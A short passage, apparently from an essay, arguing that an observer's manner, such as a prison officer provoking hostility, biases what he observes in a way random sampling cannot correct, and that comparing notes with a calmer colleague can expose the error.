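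Alexander's evidence is mostly anecdotal and can't show how much each explanation contributes. But his story about the therapists illustrates an error that random sampling wouldn't fix. If a prison officer's manner provokes hostility, he will meet hostile prisoners even if they are assigned to him at random. Guarding more prisoners would only make him surer that prisoners are hostile. He might discover his mistake by comparing notes with a calmer officer on the same wing, as Alexander did with his colleague over lunch.

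An observer's manner can't change whether someone has been to prison, but it can affect whether that person admits it.
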